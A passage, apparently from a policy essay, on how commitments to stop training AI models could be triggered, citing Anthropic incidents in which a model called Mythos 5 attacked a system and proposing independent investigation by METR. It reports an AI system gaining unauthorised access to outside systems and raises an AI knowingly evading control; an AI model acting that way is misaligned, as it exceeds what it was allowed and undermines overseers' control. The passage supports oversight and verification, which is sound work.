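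Anthropic's incidents show that interpretation can decide whether a commitment is triggered. Suppose a company had promised to stop training if one of its models attacked a system despite strong evidence that the system was real, and the attack was not an honest mistake. Mythos 5 would not have met this condition under Anthropic's July interpretation, but arguably would have under its September interpretation of the same incident.

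A trigger based only on behaviour, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, would avoid that argument. But sceptics who blame such access on bad sandboxes would see little connection between it and catastrophe, and so little reason to promise a substantial response. A trigger that would alarm them, such as an AI system knowingly evading control, is harder to verify. The parties can make verification easier by agreeing beforehand which experiments would distinguish a mistake from recklessness and who will run them. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate its four incidents independently and has given it access to transcripts and employees. An outside investigator with the same access could also decide whether a trigger had been met, so that the decision would not fall to the company that would have to stop.
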